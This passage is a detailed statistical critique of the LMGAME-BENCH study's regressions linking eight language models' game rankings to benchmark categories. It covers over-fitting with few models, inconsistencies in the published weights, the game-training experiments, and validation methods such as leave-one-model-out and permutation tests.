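τ² is 0.2 for five uncorrelated categories and 0.74 for five categories whose pairwise correlations all equal 0.68, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. Slawski and Hein show that when the target is pure noise, non-negative least squares behaves roughly like a regression with a penalty of τ² times the square of the sum of the weights. Meinshausen independently studied the method under a similar condition in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (2012).

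Requiring non-negative weights limits over-fitting much less when the predictors are uncorrelated. If the target is noise, about half of them still get positive weights by chance, and the regression over-fits. When there are more predictors than observations and they point in sufficiently varied directions, the constraint does nothing to prevent over-fitting, because some set of non-negative weights will fit any target perfectly. Predictors that all correlate positively with one another avoid this extreme case.

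Despite these results, a regression on eight models is still risky. Slawski and Hein's main guarantee is an upper bound on the extra prediction error, and this bound shrinks only as the number of observations grows. With eight models, five categories with τ² = 0.74, true weights that add up to 1, and noise with half the target's standard deviation, the bound at 60% confidence is about nine times the target's variance, which is too loose to be useful. The constraint probably helps, but tests on new models are needed to show whether it helps enough.

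### Why overlapping categories get zero weights

Positive correlation also tends to leave fewer categories with a weight above zero. With two predictors there is an exact rule. The weaker one keeps a positive weight only if

its correlation with the target > the stronger one's correlation with the target × the correlation between the two predictors.

In the four-model example, A has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, B has 0.4, and A and B have 0.8 with each other. B gets a weight of zero because 0.4 is less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The same can happen to a much better predictor. Suppose mathematics has a correlation of 0.90 with a game, coding has 0.85, and the two have 0.95 with each other. The threshold is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so coding gets a weight of zero even though it predicts the game almost as well as mathematics does. A single swap between neighbouring models could raise coding's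 correlation with the game enough to give it a positive weight.

The same thing happens when the target is random noise. Two uncorrelated predictors both get positive weights 25% of the time, but at a correlation of 0.8 this falls to about 10%. For normally distributed noise, the share is the angle between the predictors divided by 360 degrees. Slawski and Hein also found that, with 500 equally correlated predictors, the number of unnecessary positive weights fell as the correlation rose.

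This method therefore tends to produce a short list of positive weights when the categories overlap, whether or not the game depends on only a few skills.

### What squares and products add

In a linear model, each place in a category ranking changes the prediction by the same amount. A squared term lets that amount vary with rank. If K² has a weight of 0.1, its contribution grows by 0.3 between first and second place and by 1.5 between seventh and eighth. A product term lets the effect of one category depend on the rank in another. If MC has a positive weight, a worse coding rank raises the predicted rank number more for a model that also ranks poorly in mathematics.

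Polynomial terms may be realistic, but their effects are hard to estimate separately. For eight models without ties, the correlation between a rank and its square is 0.98. Hu and colleagues decided against higher-order models because the categories overlap and product terms make it hard to tell which category is responsible for a prediction.

Sign constraints cause a further problem in quadratic models, because the result can depend on whether 1 means best or worst. Reversing a ranking of eight replaces each rank r with 9 − r. If we reverse the predictors and the target together, a linear model keeps the same weights and only its offset changes. In a quadratic model, the weights on squares and products change sign, so weights that were allowed before may be forbidden.

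In the four-model example, suppose we predict the ranking in category B from A's rank and its square. Without constraints, the formula is 3.0 − 1.7A + 0.5A² when 1 is best and −2.0 + 3.3A − 0.5A² when the rankings are reversed. The predictions are equivalent, but requiring non-negative weights rules out the coefficient on A in the first formula and the coefficient on A² in the second. The R-squared values below are for fits with an unconstrained offset.

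| Weights that must be non-negative | 1 = best | 1 = worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Linear only | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Linear and squared | 0.75 | 0.64 |

When both weights are constrained to be non-negative and rank 1 is best, the fit uses only the squared term, but if the rankings are reversed, it uses only the linear term. The models are the same in both cases, so the weights partly reflect which end of the ranking is numbered 1.

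The constraint on linear terms also fails to do what Hu and colleagues intended, which was to stop the predicted rank number from falling as a benchmark's rank number rises. In the reversed formula, the linear weight is 3.3, which the constraint permits, yet the predicted rank number falls from 3.4 to 3.2 as A's rises from 3 to 4. This can happen because the linear weight is the slope of the curve at rank 0, which no model has. Constraining every weight prevents such falls, but it also rules out curves that flatten as the rank number rises. It would be better to require a non-negative slope across the ranks that models hold. That rule gives the same answer in either direction, although it needs a more general solver.

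### Turning predictions back into ranks

The regression treats ranks as ordinary numbers, so its predictions are usually not whole numbers (2.83, for example). They can also be tied or fall outside the range of possible ranks. To get a ranking, we have to sort the models by their predictions and number them in order.

Sorting the predictions works better than rounding them. In the ordinary fit to the four models, Q and R both have a prediction of 2.83, so rounding would put both third and leave no model second. Sorting gives a tie for second and third place.

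Sorting the predictions also discards the offset and the overall scale of the weights, so only the weights' relative sizes affect the order. If a linear fit has just one positive weight, the predicted order is the order in that category. The non-negative fit to the four models predicts 1.3, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.7, which puts them in the same order as category A, and any other positive weight on A would have produced the same ranking.

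## What the fit to game rankings found

A linear formula based on five benchmark categories reproduced four of the six game rankings fairly closely, but not those for Super Mario Bros. and 2048. Hu and colleagues interpreted the formula's weights as showing which skills each game requires. But the weights change considerably when other categories go into the formula, and several of the published numbers contradict one another.

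### The weights for each game

| Game | Mathematics | Coding | Language | Physics | Vision | Offset | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2.160 | 2.206 | 0.408 | 1.011 | 0.810 | 0.297 | 0.930 |
| Candy Crush | 1.275 | 2.456 | 0.678 | 3.444 | 0.002 | 0.088 | 0.864 |
| Ace Attorney | 2.430 | 0.004 | 3.392 | 0.000 | 0.962 | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Tetris | 1.979 | 2.222 | 1.759 | 0.001 | 1.356 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
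| Super Mario Bros. | 0.597 | 0.000 | 0.275 | 1.905 | 0.000 | 2.940 | 0.295 |
| 2048 | 1.880 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.332 | 0.000 | 3.130 | 0.248 |

Here r is Pearson's correlation between the predicted and actual ranks of the eight models used to fit the weights, so it doesn't measure how well the formula predicts the ranks of new models. Its square, R-squared, is the share of the variation in ranks that the formula accounts for, which is 86% for Sokoban and 6% for 2048.

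Hu and colleagues probably divided the category ranks by eight before fitting the weights. Sokoban's weights add up to 6.6, so with undivided ranks, a model that ranked eighth in every category would have a predicted Sokoban rank of about 53, though only eight models were ranked. Dividing by eight brings the prediction down to 6.9. If so, Sokoban's coding weight of 2.206 means that each place in the coding ranking moves the predicted Sokoban rank by 2.206/8, or 0.28 places.

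Hu and colleagues concluded that mathematics and coding drive the rankings in Sokoban, Tetris and 2048, and that language matters most in Ace Attorney. They also linked Sokoban, Candy Crush and Super Mario Bros. to physics and vision. Their slides for the ICLR talk on *LMGAME-BENCH* repeat most of this, but link Candy Crush and Super Mario Bros. to physics alone.

Some of these conclusions match the weights. Mathematics and coding make up two-thirds of Sokoban's total weight, and language makes up half of Ace Attorney's. But coding has no weight in 2048, and vision has almost none in Candy Crush or Super Mario Bros. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas can hardly predict the rankings in Super Mario Bros. and 2048, so the weights for those two games mean little.

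The language weight for Ace Attorney may also partly reflect memorisation of the script. Hu and colleagues asked 11 models to write out parts of the game's first two cases and compared the results with the original. The models that came closest tended to score higher in the game (r = 0.77). Hu and colleagues then renamed the characters, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason through each step. Among the six models they retested, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant, but with so few models this is weak evidence that memorisation had stopped mattering.

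### Different categories, different weights

Hu and colleagues also fitted the games with knowledge and puzzles in place of language and physics. The last column below shows the fit with the same categories except puzzles.

| Game | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Puzzles | Vision | Offset | r | r without puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1.731 | 1.482 | 1.299 | 2.426 | 0.009 | 0.106 | 0.975 | 0.947 |
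| Candy Crush | 0.916 | 1.583 | 2.188 | 3.326 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.909 | 0.839 |
| Ace Attorney | 0.680 | 0.000 | 1.579 | 4.850 | 0.003 | 0.245 | 0.852 | 0.748 |
| Tetris | 0.005 | 0.455 | 0.000 | 6.559 | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.937 | 0.812 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 1.304 | 0.737 | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.970 | 0.222 | 0.254 |
| 2048 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4.958 | 0.000 | 1.588 | 0.734 | 0.361 |

In Tetris, the weight for mathematics falls from 1.979 to 0.005 and the weight for coding falls from 2.222 to 0.455. Puzzles now have 82% of the total weight. In 2048, puzzles are the only category with any weight, and r rises from 0.248 to 0.734. Anyone who saw only this table would conclude that both games depend on puzzle-solving and that mathematics is irrelevant.

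The change follows from the previous section's rule for two overlapping predictors. With the corrected column headings and the scores from harnessed play, the Tetris ranking correlates at 0.93 with the word-puzzle benchmark NYT Connections and at 0.74 with the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.81 with each other. Mathematics would keep a positive weight beside puzzles only if its correlation with Tetris were above 0.93 × 0.81 = 0.75. Its correlation is slightly below that, so its weight is zero. Mathematics is still related to Tetris, and would have a substantial weight if it were the only predictor.

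Similarly, knowledge gets more weight when puzzles are left out of the formula. Its weight rises from zero to 3.432 in Tetris, where it becomes the largest, and from 1.579 to 4.493 in Ace Attorney.

The Ace Attorney result especially weakens the claim about language, because the fit is almost the same without a language category (r = 0.852) as with one (r = 0.853). The game may still be a test of language, but the regression can't establish that when puzzles and knowledge predict the ranking equally well. The Sokoban fits are more stable. Mathematics and coding keep sizeable weights in every version, although puzzles have the largest weight when included.

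### Inconsistencies in the published numbers

The weights above come from the arXiv version of *LMGAME-BENCH*, and anyone reusing them should first check the tables in the ICLR version. A summary of the ICLR version gives o3 an Ace Attorney score of 11.3 instead of 16, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.7 instead of 7. Those changes would break two ties in the ranking, so the fits may have changed too.

The offsets provide a check on the arXiv figures. In a least-squares fit with an offset, the average predicted rank equals the average actual rank. If the inputs are ranks divided by eight, each input averages 4.5/8 = 0.5625 when no models tie. The offset plus 0.5625 times the sum of the weights should therefore equal the average game rank, whichever categories are in the formula.

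| Game | With language and physics | With knowledge and puzzles | With knowledge, no puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| Candy Crush | 4.51 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Ace Attorney | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Tetris | 4.94 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.39 |
| 2048 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 |

Most rows agree almost exactly, which is strong evidence that Hu and colleagues divided the ranks by eight. The Sokoban average also helps show which scores they used. With the harness, and if tied models all take the best of the places they share, the Sokoban ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6, which average exactly 4. Without the harness, the average would be 3.25.

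The two clearest exceptions are Tetris and Ace Attorney in the first column. In both fits, the printed offset equals the correlation beside it to three decimal places. Somebody probably copied the correlation into the offset column by mistake. Offsets of about 0.38 for Tetris and 0.43 for Ace Attorney would remove both exceptions.

A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues probably fitted a 2048 ranking that doesn't match their published scores. The average rank of 4.38 implies that two models tied, but no two of the eight have the same published 2048 score, with or without the harness. The reported correlation is also too low. In harnessed play, the 2048 and Tetris rankings differ only in the order of o1 and o3, so any formula whose predictions correlate with the Tetris ranking at 0.825 must correlate with the 2048 ranking at 0.68 or higher. An exact fit could not have an r of only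 0.248. The poor result is therefore not good evidence that 2048 requires unusual skills.

Even the improvement to 0.734 is doubtful. When puzzles are the only predictor, the weight per place should be close to r, but here it is only 4.958/8, or 0.62. Ties could explain only part of the gap.

Adding a category can never worsen an exact fit to the same data, because the regression can give the new category a weight of zero. Yet adding puzzles lowers r for Super Mario Bros. from 0.2535 to 0.2215. Puzzles get a weight of zero, so the other weights should have stayed the same, but the weight for vision falls from 0.715 to zero. Similarly, 2048 has an r of 0.361 in a formula that uses almost only mathematics, but a lower r in the first table, where mathematics is also available. Hu and colleagues may have used different benchmarks for the same category in different fits, stopped an optimizer early,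 or misprinted some numbers.

The same reasoning limits which benchmarks the fit could have used. LiveBench-Language alone has a correlation of 0.98 with the Ace Attorney ranking, so an exact fit that used it as the language predictor could not have an r as low as 0.853.

The quadratic fits, which use knowledge, mathematics and coding, also have problems. Ten coefficients should be enough to fit eight models exactly, but Sokoban's ten positive coefficients and sizeable residual error (0.801) don't look like an exact fit. This could happen if the design matrix lacks full rank, for instance because two models have identical ranks in all three categories but different ranks in the game.

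The Sokoban row may also contain a fit to the wrong game. Its coefficients are nearly the same as those for Tetris (for example, 1.284 and 1.266 for knowledge, 0.439 and 0.423 for mathematics, and 0.758 and 0.745 for coding). They imply an average rank of roughly 4.5, which matches Tetris but not Sokoban. Hu and colleagues set the quadratic models aside as too hard to interpret, so these errors would not affect their main conclusions.

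### The low-rank decomposition

Hu and colleagues also looked for hidden abilities behind the table of ranks without choosing the categories in advance. Their method, low-rank matrix factorization, describes each model by its amounts of a few features and each benchmark by how much it draws on each feature. With four features, the approximation for model i on benchmark j is

aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + aᵢ₃b₃ⱼ + aᵢ₄b₄ⱼ,

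where the a's describe the model and the b's describe the benchmark. The algorithm chooses both sets of numbers to match the table, and researchers then name the features by looking at the benchmarks with the largest b's.

| Feature | Benchmarks with large weights | Games that draw on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language and broad knowledge | MMLU-Pro, MultiChallenge | Ace Attorney |
| 2. Coding | BigCodeBench, Aider | Candy Crush |
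| 3. Symbols and puzzles | EnigmaEval, NYT Connections | Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush |
| 4. Physical reasoning | PHYBench, EMMA | Sokoban |

Hu and colleagues infer from this that games test combinations of skills. They note that the decomposition agrees closely with the correlations between games and benchmarks, but both analyses use the same eight models, so neither independently confirms the other. The Tetris result does support the regression that included puzzles over the one that didn't.

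The names of the features are also uncertain because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a low-rank factorization is not unique. If A is the table of model features and B the table of benchmark features, then AB = (AT)(T⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix T, so mixing the features and adjusting the benchmark weights to match gives exactly the same approximation. Preferring solutions in which each benchmark uses few features narrows the choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the features correspond to real abilities.

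The paper describes feature 3 as symbolic and puzzle-solving skill, but as mathematical and spatial reasoning when it discusses Tetris and 2048, and as puzzle-solving and coding once Super Mario Bros. is added to the table.

Switching from scores to ranks can also change which games look similar. Hu and colleagues mapped the benchmarks using t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. Sokoban is close to Tetris and Ace Attorney on the map based on scores but isolated on the one based on ranks. The researchers suggest it is isolated because mistakes in Sokoban are hard to undo, but the game's rules are the same in both maps, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

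### Training on games

A training experiment gives a different kind of evidence because it changes one skill and measures the effect on others. Hu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a simplified Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris with a 4 × 4 board. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
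|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a 2D layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

Training on Sokoban improved the model at Tetris, at WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and at some forms of Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. It did not improve the model at GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The GSM8K score fell from 89.5 to 89.0, a difference of one question in a test of 256.

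Some of the gains depend on the prompt, which required the model to write out its thoughts before acting. Without that requirement, the untrained model scored 37.9 on WebShop, higher than the 19.1 the trained model scored with it. Training on Sokoban without written thoughts raised the WebShop score to 43.8, a gain of 5.9 points instead of 12.1. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from getting used to the format. But this can't account for all the gains, since the untrained model scored only 12.8 on the 2D version of Blocksworld without written thoughts, compared with the trained model's 29.5 with them.

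Hu and colleagues also trained a copy on GSM8K. It improved at mathematics but barely at Sokoban. They report little or no improvement at Tetris either, although the slides for *LMGAME-BENCH* list Tetris among the tasks that improved. A copy trained on an equal mixture of Sokoban and GSM8K improved at both, but less at each than the copy trained on that task alone.

These results are compatible with Sokoban's large weight for mathematics, because the weight and the experiment measure different things. The weight comes from differences between eight finished models, which vary in size, training data and whether they reason at length before answering. Training a model to reason well may improve both its mathematics and its Sokoban play, which would make the two rankings agree. Training on Sokoban alone can teach a model about boxes and walls without reproducing the rest of that training. Even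 if mathematical skill helps with Sokoban, there is no reason to expect training on Sokoban to improve mathematics.

Training on mathematics is the more relevant experiment, because it tests whether better mathematics leads to better play. But the model already answered 89.5% of GSM8K correctly, so training could raise that score only a little, and grade-school problems may not require the skills that AIME tests. The model was also much smaller than most of the eight in the regression, and it played an easier version of the game. A failure to transfer under these conditions does not change the correlation among the eight models, but it is evidence against interpreting the mathematics weight as how much training a model on mathematics would improve its Sokoban play.

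Other studies have found that training a model on games can improve its mathematics. The slides mention two, *SPIRAL* and *Play to Generalize*, but cast doubt on *SPIRAL*'s results because its baseline scores for one model were much lower than those reported by the model's developer. The arXiv abstract of *LMGAME-BENCH* claims that training on a single game transfers to other games and to planning tasks. The ICLR abstract no longer mentions training, but keeps the claim that games align with core capabilities.

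## Over-fitting when there are few models

A formula with five weights can closely match almost any ranking of eight models, including a random one. The arXiv version of *LMGAME-BENCH* reports no test of its formulas on other models, so it is hard to know how well they would fit those models. The closest fits are probably too good to be pure luck, but a plain average of the models' benchmark ranks, with no fitted weights, matches most of the game rankings about as well as the formulas do.

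### How well a formula fits a random ranking

Suppose somebody shuffles the game ranking so that it has nothing to do with the benchmarks. Ordinary regression with k predictors and n models will still have an expected R-squared of

k / (n − 1).

With eight models, k predictors account on average for k sevenths of the variation in a shuffled ranking. The differences between the eight ranks and their average must add up to zero, so they can vary in only seven independent directions. Each predictor lets the formula match the ranking exactly in one more direction. Shuffling spreads the variation evenly across the directions on average, so each predictor accounts for a seventh of it.

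With five predictors, the expected R-squared is 5/7, or 0.71, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between predicted and actual ranks. With seven predictors, the fit is always perfect. The result assumes that every order of the models is equally likely, that nobody looked at the game ranking when choosing the predictors, and that no predictor is a weighted sum of the others. It holds no matter how strongly the predictors correlate with one another.

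Over-fitting also makes predictions less accurate when the categories do predict the game. The table gives the average squared error of ordinary regression as a multiple of the noise variance, assuming that the true relationship is linear with random noise and that the predictors are normally distributed.

| Models | Predictors | Error on the fitted models | Error on a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
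| 8 | 5 | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 84 | 5 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

With eight models and five predictors, the error on a new model is 27 times the error on the models used in the fit, but with 84 models the two errors are nearly equal.

### How much non-negative weights help

Hu and colleagues did not allow negative weights, which makes a good fit to a random ranking much less likely. With uncorrelated predictors, about half the weights will be zero, which halves the expected R-squared to 5/14, or 0.36.

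Correlation between the predictors lowers the expected R-squared further. When the target is normally distributed noise, the expected R-squared equals the average number of positive weights divided by n − 1. Five uncorrelated predictors get 2.5 positive weights on average. If every pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.68, Epoch AI's median across categories, the average falls to about 1.2 and the expected R-squared is 0.17.

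The last two columns below give the probability that a fit to noise would match or beat the published correlations for Tetris and Sokoban.

| Type of fit, five predictors | Expected R-squared | r of 0.825 or more (Tetris) | r of 0.930 or more (Sokoban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 62% | 30% |
| Non-negative, uncorrelated predictors | 0.36 | 15% | 4% |
| Non-negative, correlations of 0.68 | 0.17 | 4% | 0.6% |

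The bottom row is the closest to the game study, because its categories overlap. On these figures, chance alone probably doesn't explain the Sokoban fit. But the calculation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that Hu and colleagues fixed the categories and benchmarks in advance, that the fit is exact, and that the eight models are independent.

### How uncertain a single correlation is

Even one correlation is imprecise with eight models. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to

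z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For an observed correlation of 0.8, z is 1.10. With eight models the standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.98. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is 0.22 to 0.96. With 84 models, it would be 0.71 to 0.87.

The formula assumes independent models and normally distributed scores, and the interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider than the formula gives. An observed correlation of 0.8 could therefore reflect a weak relationship or a nearly perfect one. With so few models, correlations of, say, 0.9 and 0.75 also don't establish that a game is closer to one category than to another.

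With eight models, Spearman's correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level, which means the squared rank differences must sum to 22 or less. The sum for Tetris and the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 is exactly 22, so their correlation is only just significant. A correlation below the threshold does not show that two benchmarks are unrelated, because even if the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of eight models would reach the threshold only about one time in five.

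### Many chances to find a pattern

Twenty benchmarks and six games make 120 pairs. If no benchmark were related to any game, about six pairs would still be significant at the 5% level, about three of them with positive correlations. These chance correlations would also tend to come in groups. LiveBench-Math and MMMU rank the eight models identically, so a game that matched one by chance would also match the other.

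The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 120 tests, this requires a correlation of at least 0.976, so the two orders must be identical or differ by one swap of neighbours. Ace Attorney and LiveBench-Language narrowly meet this standard. They agree as closely as the game's three ties allow, and only 8 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight models would agree this closely. However, this result relies on the corrected column headings, and the same correlation was part of the case for correcting them.

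The regressions offer many more chances for a lucky fit. There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven categories, and Hu and colleagues published results for two of them. If each of the 21 had an independent 4% chance of matching the Tetris fit by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 58%. The real figure is lower because the combinations share categories. But the benchmarks can vary too, and choosing one benchmark from each of five categories gives 3,464 possible formulas for each game. Nothing in the paper suggests that Hu and colleagues searched these for the best fit, but readers can't tell how many they tried.

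### Comparing with the average rank instead of chance

A model that does well on most benchmarks will probably do well on a new one, so a formula based on other benchmarks can easily beat chance. A formula that emphasises mathematics and coding shows that Sokoban depends on those categories in particular only if it predicts performance on Sokoban better than the models' average rank does.

The next table shows that comparison, using the corrected headings and the game scores with the harness. Each figure is a correlation with the game ranking. Each plain average is the mean of the category averages, so every category has the same weight.

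| Game | Published five-category fit | Plain average, same five categories | Plain average, all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Candy Crush | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tetris | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2048 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The fitted weights add very little for the four games that the published formulas fit well. A simple average of all seven categories works at least as well as the fitted weights for Sokoban, Candy Crush and Tetris, and the published 2048 fit is unreliable for other reasons. The comparison is not exact, because Hu and colleagues probably used one benchmark per category instead of an average. Still, the rankings give little reason to prefer the fitted weights to equal ones, and so little reason to interpret them as a profile of the skills each game requires.

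Much of the agreement comes from the gap between the five reasoning models and the other three. If two benchmarks agreed only on that gap and ordered the models at random within each group, their expected correlation would be 0.71.

Correlations can therefore change when only the five reasoning models are compared. The correlation between Tetris and AIME 2025 falls from 0.74 to 0.30. The word-puzzle benchmark NYT Connections, by contrast, ranks the five in exactly the same order as Tetris. A given benchmark would do this by chance one time in 120, so the match is some evidence of a more specific link. But there were 20 benchmarks, which makes it more likely that at least one would match by chance.

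With more models, researchers can detect a small improvement over the average. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with complete scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which simulate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other 11. The plain mean of the other 11 gave an R-squared of 0.771 on held-out models, and a formula that summarised them in three numbers instead of one gave 0.808.

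The improvement was probably not due to chance. The average squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. But the improvement appeared only with linear methods, and methods based on decision trees did better with the plain mean. The average was therefore difficult to improve on even in a sample twelve times as large as the game study's.

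### Formulas with less to estimate

Equal weights do well because many different sets of weights produce nearly the same predictions when categories overlap. Suppose again that five categories all have correlations of 0.68 with one another. A formula that puts all its weight on one category still produces predictions that have a correlation of 0.86 with the plain average, and for any other set of non-negative weights the correlation is at least as high. Using equal weights when the true ones are unequal therefore adds little error, while estimating five weights from eight models can add a lot.

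Ridge regression is a compromise between equal and freely fitted weights. It minimises

‖Φw − g‖² + λ‖w‖²,

so large weights increase the total that the regression is trying to reduce. If we first subtract the average from every column, which removes the need for an offset, the solution is

w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀg,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for any λ above zero, even with more predictors than models. As λ grows, the weights shrink, and their relative sizes approach the predictors' correlations with the target. When those correlations are similar, the weights end up nearly equal.

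In the earlier four-model example, ordinary regression gave the two categories weights of 1.33 and −0.67, and non-negative least squares gave them 0.8 and 0. Ridge regression with λ = 5 gives them 0.38 and 0.05, so the weaker category keeps a small positive weight instead of being dropped or getting a large negative one. Ridge regression had the lowest held-out error of the four methods that Zhu tried.

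Ridge regression needs a reasonable number of models to predict scores on one benchmark from scores on others. In *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026), its mean error fell from 0.11–0.21 with one training model to 0.04–0.10 with the largest number available, and it improved little beyond 64 models.

Another option is to fit a separate regression for each category and average the predictions. Each regression then estimates only one weight and an offset. If no ranks are tied, each weight equals that category's correlation with the game, and the averaged formula puts the models in the same order as ridge regression with a very large λ. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included a version of this in their comparison of methods because many pairs of benchmarks share too few models for a joint fit.

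### Testing on a model left out of the fit

A leave-one-model-out test measures how well a formula predicts results for a model that wasn't used to choose the formula's weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates a language model's size from its accuracy on factual questions, ran this test on a much larger sample of 93 models of known size. It refit the regression 93 times, each time leaving out one model and predicting its size. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of two.

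Ranks need extra care because the remaining models' ranks reveal the missing one. If we remove the first of eight models and keep the original numbers, the others still hold places 2 to 8, so the missing rank must be 1. The average rank also rises from 4.5 to 5. A forecast that always used the average of the other seven would therefore predict a worse rank for a better model. Its correlation with the true ranks would be −1 and its R-squared −0.31, so an R-squared of zero would no longer mean "no better than the average".

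Recomputing the ranks each time avoids this problem:

1. Remove one model and rank the other seven from 1 to 7 on every benchmark and in the game.
2. Fit the formula to those seven.
3. On each benchmark, count how many of the seven beat the missing model and add 0.5, which places it between its neighbours.
4. Put these positions into the formula to predict its position in the game.
5. Compare the prediction with its actual position, calculated in the same way.
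6. Repeat for each of the eight models and combine the errors.

The average position among the seven is now always 4, so a forecast with no information has an R-squared of exactly zero.

For example, in the invented mathematics and game rankings from the first section, model A was first in mathematics, so none of the other seven models beats it and its position is 0.5. The regression fitted to those seven predicts a position of 1.1 for A in the game, but three models beat it there, so its true position is 3.5. Predicting all eight models this way gives an R-squared of 0.49, down from 0.54 in the original fit. The drop is small because the formula has only one predictor. A formula with five categories would probably lose much more.

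Any choice that depends on the data has to be made inside the test. Suppose a researcher uses all eight models to find the best five categories, then runs a leave-one-model-out test with those categories. The left-out model has already influenced the choice, so the result will look too good. Nested selection prevents this by choosing the categories and benchmarks with a second leave-one-out test on the seven remaining models, and only then predicting the eighth. With 3,464 candidate formulas, that takes 8 × 7 × 3,464 = 193,984 small regressions for each game, which is easy for a computer. If the chosen categories change depending on which model is left out, that is a sign that the data can't identify the best ones.

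Zhu followed the same principle but held out models in five groups instead of one at a time. Each time, Zhu recomputed the scaling of the scores and the summary numbers from the training models alone, and chose the ridge penalty by splitting those models again.

Leave-one-model-out results are still imprecise with only eight models, because they consist of eight predictions from heavily overlapping training sets. They should also include average rank as a baseline. Even if a formula predicts the held-out models well, it is not evidence that particular categories matter unless it predicts better than average rank does. Testing on later models would be more demanding, since Hu and colleagues could apply their original weights to GPT-5 and Grok 4 without refitting.

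### An exact permutation test

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a fit as good as the observed one. Eight models have only 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can try them all:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real game ranking, including any choice of categories and benchmarks, and record the correlation.
2. Reassign the game ranks to the models in every possible order and run the same procedure each time.
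3. Calculate the share of orders, including the real one, whose correlation is at least as high as the recorded one. This share is the p-value.

The test requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed and no adjustment for ties or non-negative weights. Repeating the search for categories in every shuffle also corrects for the number of formulas tried. Searching all 3,464 formulas would take about 140 million regressions per game.

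A small p-value would show only that the game ranking is related to the benchmarks in some way, and the gap between reasoning models and the rest could produce one by itself. A stricter version of the test shuffles the five reasoning models among themselves and the other three among themselves, which leaves 5! × 3! = 720 orders. The p-value then depends on agreement within the groups. It can't fall below 1/720, or about 0.0014, so no result from this version could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests.

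### Why related models count for less

All these methods treat each model as a separate piece of evidence. But four of the eight models in the game study come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so an unusual result for one is likely to recur in the others.

For estimating an average, there is a simple formula for the loss of information. If the errors of models from the same developer have a correlation of c, and those of other pairs have none, the eight models are worth

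64 / (8 + 14c)

independent ones. The 14 counts each related pair twice, with six pairs from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. If c is 0.5, the eight models are worth only about 4.3. The formula doesn't apply exactly to correlations or regressions, and nobody knows the true value of c for these models. But the confidence intervals above are probably too narrow.

Errors in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cluster by model family. The regression put several small variants of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, at about 0.3 to 0.4 times their true size, and both Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B at roughly four times theirs. Two misses within one family are weaker evidence against the method than two misses on unrelated models.

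Variants of one model can also make prediction look more accurate than it is. If a model appears twice, at different reasoning settings, one version can be used to predict the other in a leave-one-model-out test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one row per model for this reason. Zhu kept different settings as separate entries in the main analysis, then repeated it with 89 distinct models. The improvement over the plain mean was almost the same, 0.038 compared with 0.037 in the main analysis, so the duplicates did not account for the result.

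A researcher who wants to predict the ranks of a new developer's models should leave out all of one developer's models at a time. In the game study, removing OpenAI's models would leave only four, too few to estimate five weights.

### Predicting human ratings from four models

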